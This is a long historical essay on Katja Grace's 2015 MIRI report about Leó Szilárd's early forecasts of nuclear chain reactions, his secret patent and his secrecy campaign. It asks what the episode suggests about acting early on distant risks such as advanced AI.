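# Katja Grace's 2015 case study of Leó Szilárd's early warning about nuclear weapons

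## Why MIRI studied Szilárd and how the study was designed

Leó Szilárd (1898–1964) was a Hungarian-born physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, years before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one. He later helped Enrico Fermi build the first nuclear reactor, and then opposed the use of the bomb. In October 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California that works on risks from advanced AI, published *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, Katja Grace's 72-page report on him. In its announcement, *New report*, MIRI said it wanted to check the story that Szilárd predicted nuclear weapons years in advance and acted successfully to reduce the danger, and to find out whether the episode holds lessons for AI and other disruptive technologies.

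Grace found that the story is partly true. Szilárd made several correct and important predictions, and his efforts to keep results secret probably slowed the German nuclear project when averaged over the ways things might have gone, though Germany fell far behind the United States for unrelated reasons. The letter that he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a government committee, but that committee does not appear to have caused the American programme to speed up later.

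Popular accounts give Szilárd more credit. Richard Rhodes opens *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* with Szilárd waiting at a London stoplight on September 12, 1933, a passage that the historian Alex Wellerstein reproduces on his blog, Restricted Data. According to Physics World's 2023 profile *Leo Szilard*, the letter to Roosevelt eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. The story also has support from the historian Spencer Weart, who wrote in *Physics Today* that Szilárd alone had concentrated on the problems of nuclear energy and secrecy for over five years before they became urgent.

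Grace was a research assistant at MIRI in 2015. She runs AI Impacts, a project that tries to answer decision-relevant questions about the future of AI (Hear This Idea, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*). Daniel Filan's 2021 podcast episode *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* introduces her as a researcher who surveys AI researchers about when they expect superhuman AI and looks for weak points in the arguments that AI could be catastrophic.

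### The doubt behind the project

MIRI had been interested in cases like Szilárd's since at least 2013, when Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, was emailing Jonah Sinick about whether anyone can usefully prepare for a technology so far ahead of time. In those emails, released as *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick 2013), Muehlhauser mentioned a paragraph of successful forecasts that he had cut from an earlier paper because he and a colleague had no time to check whether they were reading the events fairly. He suggested that Sinick look into these forecasts, one of which was a 1975 analysis of nuclear plant safety that had correctly predicted several details of the Three Mile Island accident.

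For a public post on the same project, *Can we know what to do about AI?: An Introduction*, Muehlhauser and his collaborator brainstormed a list of people who had predicted something ten or more years ahead and used the prediction to decide what to do. The list includes Szilárd for trying to keep "his patent of the atomic bomb" secret from Germany. That wording needed checking. According to Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told her in April 2014 that the patent did not cover a fission bomb, since nobody had yet discovered fission.

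A more pointed doubt came from Alexander Berger of GiveWell, an organisation that researches where charitable money does the most good. Grace and her colleagues asked Berger what made efforts to prepare for AI look unpromising to him. From that conversation they chose six features, which Grace (2015) sets out in *The Asilomar Conference*, a companion report that MIRI published shortly before the one on Szilárd:

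- Novelty: the predicted event is relatively unlike problems that people have seen before.
- Low scientific concern: highly credentialed and credible scientists are not very worried.
- Complex prediction: the forecast is relatively complicated, for instance more so than the basic physics of climate change.
- Specificity of solution: the response is useful only against the predicted problem. It adds no basic research or general capacity that would be worth having anyway.
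- Low feedback: people get one shot at the problem, instead of many attempts with frequent news of how they are doing.
- Early action: someone predicts an event and begins to act fifteen years or more before its predicted date.

Two of these criteria need explanation. A problem that happens only once can still allow good feedback if people can measure something closely tied to it. Grace gives the example of a fear that climate change will halt the ocean current that warms Europe. Nobody can practise preventing that, but anyone confident that carbon dioxide drives the risk can measure carbon dioxide. For early action, Grace counts the fifteen years to the date when the forecaster expected the danger, so a case can qualify even if the danger arrives sooner. Judging a case therefore means knowing what the forecaster believed at the time, which is often harder to establish than what happened.

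Grace also did not think that AI safety work had all six features equally. For example, basic research in decision theory looked fairly valuable even if AI posed no danger, while methods for containing a dangerous system did not.

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), a page from the same line of research, describes how this history could count against preparing for AI. People have suggested that AI safety efforts have the six features and that very few successful efforts have had them, so AI safety efforts may fail too. But a short list of successes could mean either that most such attempts failed or that few were made. Two successes would be an encouraging record out of three attempts but a dismal one out of two hundred. Only a high rate of failure would justify pessimism about AI. If such attempts are merely rare, the past provides little evidence either way.

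The argument therefore needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to help judge its chances. For each candidate, AI Impacts wanted to know how well it fits the class, whether it succeeded and, if not, how it failed. One case cannot establish how often such efforts succeed. Szilárd's is also a poor case for estimating this, because he came to MIRI's attention as someone whose forecast had come true. Someone who spent the 1930s preparing for a weapon that never arrived would be much harder to find. A close look at Szilárd can still show whether the class contains any successes and how early action helps or fails to help.

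Berger later became chief executive of Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work on a large scale. In a September 2026 interview with Ben Smith, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he said that the world was now seeing what his colleagues had predicted many years before. His remark is about the accuracy of the forecasts, which Grace's method separates from the question of whether acting on them early did any good.

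### How Grace graded a past effort

The Asilomar report shows the full method. It covers the 1975 conference at which scientists, mostly biologists, agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Grace asked how similar the conference was to efforts to prepare for AI, how successful it was, and what else people working on present-day risks might learn from it.

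Judging whether an effort succeeded involves several questions, because it can go right at one stage and wrong at the next. Whether the forecast was correct is a separate question from whether it was reasonable given what people knew, since a small chance of a very large disaster may justify precautions even when the disaster will probably not happen. Grace wrote that one should not penalise scientists merely for having urged caution. The actions people take may also achieve an intermediate goal, such as getting colleagues to observe a moratorium, without bringing the ultimate goal any nearer. Grace found that most of the main actions around Asilomar met their immediate goals, but added that this was perhaps to be expected, as she had picked those actions afterwards for their importance.

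The hardest thing to judge is the counterfactual effect, the difference an action made compared with what would have happened without it. The organisms feared at Asilomar turned out not to exist, so Grace had to ask how much the precautions would have helped if they had. She imagined organisms that escape from a laboratory about once a month, and safety procedures that halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the problem, but if a single escape would wreck civilisation, they only delay the disaster by about a month. Nuclear weapons were real, so judging Szilárd's effect means imagining the same war without his patent, his campaign for secrecy or his letter.

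The Asilomar conference was a weak precedent for AI safety because many leading biologists shared the concern and the risks they addressed were overwhelmingly immediate. Those risks proved almost non-existent, though the conference improved general laboratory safety and, as MIRI wrote when announcing the results, plausibly averted regulation.

Szilárd seems like a better candidate, since he acted early and largely alone. MIRI's two stated aims for his case were to test the success story and to look for lessons, which match two of the Asilomar questions. The remaining question, about similarity to AI work, also came up in the research. AI Impacts used the Szilárd report to judge how novel the threat was, how much feedback Szilárd could expect and how interested other scientists were.

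Grace wrote that drawing lessons from Asilomar required subjective judgements about complex situations, based on scattered information, and that she could not guarantee hers were accurate or relevant. Toby Ord (2022), a philosopher who thanks Grace for comments on a later report about the atomic bomb, recommends treating that history as another traveller's account of a nearby land, not as a map. That seems about right when drawing lessons from only one or two cases.

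### The evidence

Grace consulted primary and secondary sources and conducted two interviews for the Szilárd report. Nearly every sentence in the passages that AI Impacts reproduces has a reference, and in the Asilomar report the notes and references take up more pages than the main text.

One of the interviews was with Wellerstein, who teaches science and technology studies at the Stevens Institute of Technology and specialises in government secrecy. Many of the questions follow the distinctions above. Grace asked how Szilárd meant his patent to help and whether it did, how far off he thought the German threat was, why other physicists disagreed with him, and whether his actions were reasonable given the risk. She also asked for other cases in which somebody had predicted a problem many years ahead and done something useful about it. Wellerstein said that at the end of the Second World War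 many people foresaw "push-button" war with nuclear-tipped rockets but did little about it except invest in the technology.

Grace then asked Wellerstein how far scholars agree with his answers. He replied that most historical accounts present Szilárd as an unambiguous visionary and the Einstein letter as the start of the Manhattan Project. He did not expect serious historians of science to find his own, less admiring account very controversial, but he acknowledged that his interpretations were stronger than usual. The report's conclusion about the letter is close to Wellerstein's view, so readers who doubt him on this point have some reason to doubt the report too. Grace did not adopt all of his opinions, however. He was fairly sure that Szilárd took out the patent to get the attention of the British authorities, but MIRI's summary of her findings leaves the motive open.

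MIRI also warned that the conclusions "have not been separately vetted". They are one researcher's reading of the record, and the institute that published them had an interest in the answer because its own work relied on the premise that early action on a distant risk can help. Neither case study found a clear success, which is mildly reassuring.

### The physics behind the forecast

An atom's nucleus consists of positively charged protons and uncharged neutrons. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932. A nucleus repels positively charged particles but not neutrons, so even a slow neutron can enter it and trigger a change.

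In most such changes the nucleus gains or loses a particle or two. In fission, which physicists discovered in late 1938, a heavy nucleus such as uranium splits into two lighter ones and releases a great deal of energy. It also releases a few neutrons, called secondary neutrons. Wellerstein told Grace that the accepted average for uranium is about 2.5 per fission. If those neutrons split further nuclei, which release more neutrons, the result is a chain reaction.

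Whether the chain grows depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. One initial fission leads to about *kⁿ* fissions *n* rounds later. If *k* is below 1, the chain dies out. At exactly 1 it runs steadily, as in a reactor, and above 1 it grows exponentially.

If *k* is 2, the number of fissions doubles each round, and the 80th doubling splits 2⁸⁰ nuclei, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. That is roughly half a kilogram of uranium-235, since 235 grams contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms. Each fission releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so the 80th doubling releases about 3.9 × 10¹³ joules, equal to about 9 kilotons of TNT. All the earlier rounds combined release nearly as much energy again, for a total of around 18 kilotons. In a bomb, each round takes about 10 billionths of a second, so the whole process takes less than a millionth of a second, and the last ten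 rounds release 99.9% of the energy.

A real bomb needs much more than a kilogram of uranium, because neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of them. The critical mass is the smallest amount in which *k* reaches 1, around 50 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235. A tamper, a heavy shell around the lump, lowers the critical mass by reflecting neutrons back. It also holds the metal together slightly longer, so more of those last rounds can take place.

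The doubling argument doesn't depend on fission, because it works for any reaction that one neutron can start and that releases two. Szilárd already had this idea in 1933. Weart describes him imagining that bombarding some element with a particle could make it radioactive so that it emitted two particles. He did not know which element would do this, or whether any would.

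## 1933–1938: the chain reaction forecast and the secret patent

Szilárd left Germany in the spring of 1933, soon after Hitler came to power. By September he was in London, where he had helped to find posts for other refugee scholars but had none himself. In his *Reminiscences* (1968), transcribed from conversations taped around 1960, Szilárd describes how the idea came to him. In 1932 he had read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war set in 1956. It impressed him, but he took it as fiction. Then, in London, he saw a newspaper report of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, who called talk of industrial-scale atomic energy "moonshine". Szilárd was thinking about this while crossing Southampton Row when he realized that an element that absorbs one neutron and emits two could sustain a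 chain reaction, given enough of it in one place.

Szilárd's first candidate was beryllium. According to the masses published at the time, a beryllium nucleus weighed more than two helium nuclei and a neutron, so breaking it into those pieces would release energy. Szilárd supposed that a neutron had to hit the nucleus to break it up. But the published mass of helium was wrong, as the physicist Hans Bethe later discovered. With the correct masses, breaking up beryllium takes about 1.6 million electronvolts (MeV, the usual unit of nuclear energy), so each step of the chain would use up energy instead of releasing it.

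Szilárd also planned to test all 92 elements one by one, and estimated that £2,000 would pay for the apparatus and for someone to do the boring work. Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader, tried to raise the money and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilárd that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. But Michael Polanyi, a chemist at Manchester, thought someone should do the experiment.

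### What Szilárd wrote in 1934

Szilárd first applied for patents in March 1934. According to the passage of Grace's report that AI Impacts quotes, his amendments of 28 June and 4 July described a chain of uncharged particles with about the mass of a proton, the critical mass, the tamper and the potential for explosives. An undated draft among his papers, *Transmutation of chemical elements*, contains the working. Szilárd imagined a hollow sphere of reacting material with a weak source of neutrons inside, and wrote an equation for the density of neutrons *s* at a distance *r* from the centre:

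D · d²(*rs*)/d*r*² + A · *rs* = 0

Here D = *aw*/3 describes how quickly neutrons spread out, and A = *w*/(*fa*) describes how quickly they multiply. In these formulas, *a* is the average distance a neutron travels between collisions, *w* is its speed, and *f* is the average number of collisions needed to produce one new neutron. For a shell much wider than it is thick, surrounded by empty space, the critical thickness is about (π/2) · *a* · √(*f*/3). If a neutron travels 5 centimetres between collisions and ten collisions produce one new neutron, the critical thickness is about 14 centimetres.

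Szilárd wrote that just below that thickness, a weak source could yield a thousand times as many neutrons as it supplied, and that above it "we can produce an explosion". He added that a covering of water or lead would lower the critical thickness, as a tamper does.

All of this holds for any material, but his ideas about the material itself were much weaker. In the draft he considered chains of ordinary neutrons in beryllium, uranium or thorium, chains in which neutrons alternate with gamma rays, and chains that need a double neutron, a particle with twice the mass of an ordinary one. The published patent includes an example of the last type, in which carbon absorbs a double neutron and emits a single one, which beryllium then absorbs, emitting a double neutron. Calculated with modern masses, one full round would release about 3.3 MeV, compared with roughly 200 MeV for a fission. Worse,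 each round ends with no more particles than it began with, so *k* could never rise above 1, and double neutrons do not hold together long enough to take part.

### The War Office and the Admiralty

An inventor needed the War Office or the Admiralty to make a British patent secret. Section 30 of the *Patents and Designs Act 1907* allowed him to assign an improvement in "munitions of war" to either department. If the department then certified that secrecy was in the public interest, the Patent Office had to keep the papers in a sealed packet.

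The War Office turned Szilárd down twice. After the first refusal, it arranged for him to explain his ideas to its Director of Radiological Research at Woolwich on 27 September 1935. Eleven days later, Coombes (1935), the Director of Artillery, wrote to Szilárd's representatives and confirmed that the department saw no reason to keep the specification secret.

The Admiralty accepted Szilárd's patent in February 1936. Frederick Lindemann, who directed the Clarendon Laboratory in Oxford, where Szilárd then worked, had written a letter supporting him. (AI Impacts calls Lindemann Alexander, his middle name according to the Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue *LINDEMANN, Frederick Alexander*.) Szilárd asked for no payment and told the Admiralty that his process could contribute to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs" and that foreign powers might use them.

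### Grading the forecasts

| Forecast | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A neutron chain reaction is possible | The first reactor ran in December 1942 | Right |
| It needs a critical size, which a surrounding layer can reduce | True of reactors and bombs | Right |
| It will work through beryllium, double neutrons or similar | It works through fission, which almost nobody had foreseen | Wrong |
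| Bombs could be "very many thousand times" stronger than ordinary ones | The Hiroshima bomb equalled about 15,000 tonnes of TNT | Right |
| Such bombs could be critical in the war with Germany | Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test | Fair warning, but it did not happen |
| When the weapons would arrive | 1945; Szilárd seems to have given no date | Cannot be scored |

Szilárd's forecast of explosive power was accurate or, if anything, too low. An American 500-pound bomb of the Second World War held about 120 kilograms of TNT, so the Hiroshima bomb was some 125,000 times as powerful. It was also about 2,300 times as powerful as Britain's largest conventional bomb, the Grand Slam, which was equivalent to about 6.5 tonnes of TNT.

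Physicists already knew that a nuclear reaction releases something like a million times the energy of a chemical one, but nobody could know in 1936 whether enough nuclei would react before the material blew itself apart. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out that a bomb using slow neutrons would fail this way. A slow neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to hit a uranium nucleus, and in that time the uranium expands enough to let the neutrons escape. The explosion would be no stronger than that of a similar amount of ordinary explosive. A powerful bomb needs a material that reacts with fast neutrons, and in 1936 Szilárd had no evidence that one existed.

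MIRI counts among Szilárd's successes his forecast about Germany, that such bombs "could play a critical role in the ongoing conflict". He must have made the forecast in this form after the patent, because there was no war in 1936. It was reasonable as a claim about what could happen, since a slightly longer war or a slightly faster bomb project might have borne it out, but it failed as a prediction because Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945 and the first test took place on 16 July. Szilárd was better at predicting when war would come. He wrote to Polanyi in the mid-1930s that he would stay in England until one year before the war and then move to New York. He arrived in January 1938, twenty months before the war began.

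The lack of a date matters because Grace's fifteen-year criterion depends on when the forecaster expected the danger. AI Impacts thought it quite plausible that Szilárd expected nuclear weapons at least fifteen years after 1934. But the closest he seems to have come to giving a date was in May 1936, when he told physicists at Cambridge that there was a remote possibility of an industrial revolution in the not too distant future, which could mean almost any year.

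He also told them that if no heavy form of the neutron existed, nuclear industry would stay very limited and physicists would not really need to worry about such patents. He was clearly wrong on this, the most important question, because the first reactor ran on ordinary neutrons six years later.

### What the patent was for

Wellerstein thinks that Szilárd wanted official attention, and he explained to Grace how a secret patent could attract it. A claim to military secrecy would force security and technical people to examine the idea closely, and Szilárd hoped that they would then fund research. On this view, he never expected a patent to stop the Germans. Szilárd himself remembered wanting secrecy. Having read Wells, he knew what a chain reaction would mean, and assigning the patent to the government was the only way to keep it from becoming public. Popular accounts go further, such as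 the Space.com article *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*, which describes the purpose as keeping Germany from building the bomb first.

These motives are hard to separate because, under the law, Szilárd had to persuade officials that the invention mattered to get secrecy. He would have gone to Woolwich and written to the Admiralty in much the same way whichever motive he had. His recollections also date from long after Hiroshima, when it was natural to remember having been careful.

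By May 1936, though, Szilárd was already telling the Cambridge physicists that he had deliberately kept patents mentioning multiple neutrons unpublished, because such references were either misleading or dangerous. He also suggested that scientists might use patents to gain some influence over a dangerous development, a motive that doesn't fit neatly with either account. Secrecy seems to me the likelier main purpose by 1936, though Szilárd was short of research money and would surely have welcomed the Admiralty's.

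MIRI concludes that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the attention of the military. The patent itself stayed secret until September 1949, but Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin without Szilárd's ideas and published their results openly. The Admiralty took the papers but provided no funding.

In 1949 Szilárd was trying to have the patent's secrecy lifted. Perrin (1949), an official in the British government's atomic energy division, replied that his colleagues saw no need to maintain it. The principle of the chain reaction was public by then, so their indifference is weak evidence about whether secrecy made sense in 1936. They also thought the patent was legally invalid and objected, fairly, that it relied on isotopes for which there was no evidence.

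### Visionary or crank?

Wellerstein called Szilárd "half-crank and half-visionary" in his interview with Grace, and a month later published a blog post entitled *Szilard's chain reaction: visionary or crank?* He argues that there was no good reason in 1934 to think the idea would work, and he does not think the physicists who ignored Szilárd were fools. The scheme needed a nuclear process that nobody had observed, no experiment supported it, and some of the reactions Szilárd proposed would not have released energy.

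William Lanouette, Szilárd's biographer, is more admiring. He thinks Szilárd is relatively obscure partly because he was so brilliant that he was too far ahead of his time, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's summary of *William Lanouette's Interview*.

In his March 1934 application, Szilárd named uranium and thorium as elements that might sustain a chain reaction. He picked them because they emit alpha particles, which does not show that an element can sustain a chain reaction. He added that other elements might be suitable without showing any sign of it, which covers most of the periodic table. A reader in 1934 therefore had no reason to single out uranium, as a reader who knows about Hiroshima will. Szilárd's guesses look like a design for a reactor when readers remember uranium but forget beryllium, the double neutrons and the gamma-ray chains.

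It would be just as unfair to count every wrong guess against him equally. Szilárd's central claim, which was correct in 1933, was that if some element emits two neutrons for each one it absorbs, a large enough mass of it will sustain a chain reaction. He listed many possible reactions because he did not know which would work, and he needed only one. The errors in the patent also can't explain all the scepticism, since Rutherford had dismissed atomic power before Szilárd began writing the patent. I think the War Office was right to doubt the physics, but keeping a sealed packet would have taken almost no money or effort, and £2,000 was a small price for testing an idea with such consequences.

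It is less clear whether the tests would have succeeded. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilárd was starting at the wrong end of the periodic table, with iridium, element 77. This doesn't match Szilárd's account, in which he began with beryllium, element 4, planned to go through all the elements, and experimented on indium, element 49, in 1938. Iridium may be a slip for indium, but Szilárd ended with indium rather than starting with it. Wellerstein's broader point still holds, because Szilárd was not concentrating on uranium. Wellerstein also notes that Szilárd was not a great experimentalist, and that Fermi had bombarded uranium by 1935 without recognising fission.

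Still, a full survey would have reached uranium, and Szilárd, unlike Fermi, would have been looking for extra neutrons. He also had a suitable neutron source. In the summer of 1934, he and T. A. Chalmers, a physicist at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, had shown that gamma rays from radium knock slow neutrons out of beryllium. With a source of this kind, he and Walter Zinn needed only an afternoon in March 1939 to detect the fast neutrons that uranium gives off. According to Physics World, Szilárd was later glad that he had not begun the search in Britain, because it might have led to Germany getting the bomb first.

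By the end of 1938, Szilárd had given up. His indium experiments had a more ordinary explanation than he had hoped, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. Anyone judging his forecasts that week, including Szilárd himself, would have called them a failure, but Hahn and Strassmann's paper appeared about two weeks later.

Szilárd heard about fission in January from his friend Eugene Wigner in Princeton, and says he saw at once that it should release neutrons. Heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than medium-sized ones, so the two halves of a split uranium nucleus start with too many and should shed some. On 26 January he cabled the Admiralty to cancel his withdrawal. Wellerstein thinks the real benefit of the five years was that Szilárd was better prepared than anyone to recognise the reaction he had been looking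 for.

That is true, but by Szilárd's account Fermi independently thought of the same possibility within weeks, without five years of preparation. Szilárd's head start may have been less in the physics than in being ready to act on it. He had already thought about bombs and secrecy, and he knew how to test uranium. He sent to Oxford for a block of beryllium he had ordered for this kind of experiment, and borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium.

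## 1939–1942: secrecy among physicists and the letter to Roosevelt

In January 1939, before he had tested uranium himself, Szilárd began asking other physicists to voluntarily keep quiet about any neutrons they found. A fever delayed him for a week or more. Meanwhile Fermi, who had reached Columbia University from Italy only weeks earlier, talked about chain reactions at a private meeting in Washington. Isidor Rabi, a colleague of Fermi's, passed on Szilárd's request for secrecy and reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!"

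Fermi told Szilárd and Rabi that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, which he put at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. By Szilárd's account, both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Fermi stayed doubtful for a long time. Byers (2002) reports in *Fermi and Szilard* that when the physicist Mark Oliphant visited Fermi in the spring of 1941, Fermi was interested only in whether a reactor would work, not in bombs.

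### The attempt to keep the neutrons secret

On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was the only one besides Columbia's doing this kind of experiment. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, explains why the letter had little effect. Szilárd presented it as background to a cable he might send later. Two days after Szilárd's letter, Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned his own work on fission but not secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed that Szilárd had dropped the idea of secrecy. Their note in *Nature* on 18 March reported that fission releases neutrons.

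The Columbia physicists already knew that fission released neutrons. Szilárd and Zinn had seen them on 3 March, and Fermi's team had found them with a different experiment. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops entered what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later, Szilárd and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disagreed but agreed to accept the majority's wish. When they learned of the French note, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilárd objected that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission.

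He was right that this number mattered more. By modern measurements, about 56% of the slow neutrons that natural uranium absorbs cause fission. If each fission releases two neutrons, as the Columbia group estimated, then each absorbed neutron yields about 1.1 new ones, so almost none can be lost to escape or to absorption in other materials. With the accepted figure of 2.5, the yield is about 1.4. With 3.5, it would be nearly 2, and a chain reaction would look easy.

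On 31 March, Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a friend of Joliot-Curie's colleague Hans Halban, cabled Paris with a plan he and Szilárd had drafted. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promptly agreed to support the plan. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep the important results from military experts. He still drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to delay publication, though he apparently did not post it at once. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilárd convinced the American, British and Danish scientists.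 That is fair, although their promises had to last only a week or two.

Joliot-Curie had several reasons to refuse. He believed in open science, and his group hoped to raise money for nuclear power, which would be harder if somebody else published first. The French also thought a bomb was many years away, because they imagined one made of tons of natural uranium. And they doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them, but neither wrote to them.

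They cabled back that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported the Carnegie group's work. They had misunderstood that work, which concerned delayed neutrons. These come out seconds after a fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction by themselves. Szilárd explained this the next day, but Joliot-Curie replied that he would publish.

Even without such accidents, the plan was fragile because one refusal could end it. If six laboratories had each been 90% likely to comply, the chance of all six complying would have been only about half. George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, now decided that the university's papers should appear too. He was partly misinformed. Rabi thought the results had leaked because Maurice Goldhaber in Illinois knew them, but Szilárd had told Goldhaber in confidence. The Columbia papers came out on 15 April,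 and the second French paper followed on 22 April, with an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission.

### The French paper and the first government programmes

Two days after the French paper appeared, the Hamburg physical chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office. They said the newest developments in nuclear physics would probably make possible an explosive many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, and that the first country to use it would have an unsurpassable advantage. The letter reached Kurt Diebner, a physicist in army ordnance, who took it to Hans Geiger, the inventor of the radiation counter. Geiger recommended going ahead, and the War Office agreed. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, German scientists "sprang into action", as Szilárd had feared.

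Georg Joos, another German physicist, wrote separately to the education ministry. In Britain, G. P. Thomson decided to warn his government and start experiments with uranium. Weart thinks the French work may have encouraged Soviet physicists as well.

MIRI's summary is that the publication caused several powers to begin nuclear weapons programmes. That is a little too strong, because these were small research efforts and much of their work was on reactors. They would probably also have begun before long even if the Paris group had not published. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another once they knew about fission. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, describe the possibility of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939, though most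 physicists expected the next generation to build it, if anyone did. The French figure was too high and made a bomb look closer than that.

Still, even a short pact could have helped, because French, British and German scientists stopped publishing on fission anyway when war began in September. If Joliot-Curie had agreed, the German programme might have started some months later, with its physicists already busy with other war work.

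### How secrecy returned in 1940

MIRI's statement that Szilárd's effort "largely ended" with Joliot-Curie's refusal is true only of the international pact. Physicists in the neutral United States went on publishing, but Szilárd kept trying to persuade them to keep their work secret.

In February 1940 Szilárd sent the *Physical Review* a long paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, and asked the editor to delay it. He also used the paper as a threat. In a letter forwarded to the White House, Einstein wrote that it would be published unless somebody held it up. In April Szilárd persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student in Fermi's group, to hold back his thesis on neutron absorption in uranium. Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, and Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish that either. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilárd's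 side this time. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilárd a paper on how a reactor could turn uranium-238, the common form of the metal, into a new element, plutonium, that should itself undergo fission. Turner also agreed to delay publication.

None of this bound physicists Szilárd had not reached. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley on making neptunium, the step before plutonium. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had found a better method than persuading authors one at a time. As chair of a National Research Council subcommittee, he asked journal editors to send it every paper on fission before publication. The subcommittee cleared harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers, promising to publish them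 later with their original dates. Within weeks this system covered American fission research.

Breit had talked at length with Szilárd and Wigner, so Szilárd deserves some of the credit. But the fall of France probably did more to persuade people. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Wellerstein considers the self-censorship campaign Szilárd's most important role, because it got physicists thinking about security and led to a review system that the government later absorbed. Civilian agencies took over the secrecy first, then the army. The people who set it up expected it to be temporary.

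### Whether secrecy slowed Germany

The graphite measurement was the result most likely to have made a difference among those Szilárd helped to withhold. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons are much more likely to cause fission in uranium-235. The practical choices were graphite and heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each contain an extra neutron. Graphite was far easier to obtain. But in January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe reported that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and Germany came to rely on heavy water, nearly all of it from one plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

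Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. On this view, it would have exposed a mistake by Bothe. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) reanalyses the American and German experiments and argues that both men used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, but that Bothe was right about the graphite Germany had. The raw materials differed, as American manufacturers had very pure petroleum coke and Germany, according to a summary by EPJ, the family of journals that published the study, did not.

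Purity matters this much because of impurities such as boron, which absorbs slow neutrons about 200,000 times as strongly as carbon, atom for atom. Four parts per million of boron by weight are enough to double graphite's neutron absorption.

If the newer study is right, Bothe's conclusion about German graphite was correct, and secrecy kept Germany from learning that someone else had much better graphite. Knowing this might have led Germany to search harder for a way to purify its own, but it would still have had to produce the purer graphite. German physicists also might not have noticed the news. According to Ord, Soviet scientists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and apparently nobody in Germany took it up, though a paper with Fermi's name on it would have been harder to miss.

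Szilárd's other successes probably hindered Germany less. Werner Heisenberg, its leading theoretical physicist, sent the army the first part of his own report on reactors in December 1939, two months before Szilárd finished his paper. German physicists also worked out the plutonium route in July 1940, so suppressing Turner's paper delayed Germany by weeks at most.

The German project lagged for many other reasons. Hitler's persecution had driven out many of the country's best physicists. Most of the project's reactor experiments used layers of uranium, and the team did not try a more efficient lattice until February 1945. Above all, Germany never committed industrial resources on the scale of the American project, which employed 125,000 people at its peak.

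Historians disagree about why. Meyer and Schwarz (2015) review the main positions in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*. Thomas Powers held that Heisenberg deliberately killed the project, while Paul Lawrence Rose held that he wanted a bomb but misunderstood critical mass and thought it would take tons of uranium-235. Meyer and Schwarz reject Rose's reading of the physics. They point out that Heisenberg told the army in 1939–40 that an explosive needed almost pure uranium-235, and argue that the equations in his report allowed a rough estimate of the critical mass, though he did not include one. Heisenberg set out the theory and gave a critical radius of 6.2 centimetres in a lecture on 14 August 1945, about a week after Hiroshima, while he was interned in England. None of these explanations depends on what American journals printed.

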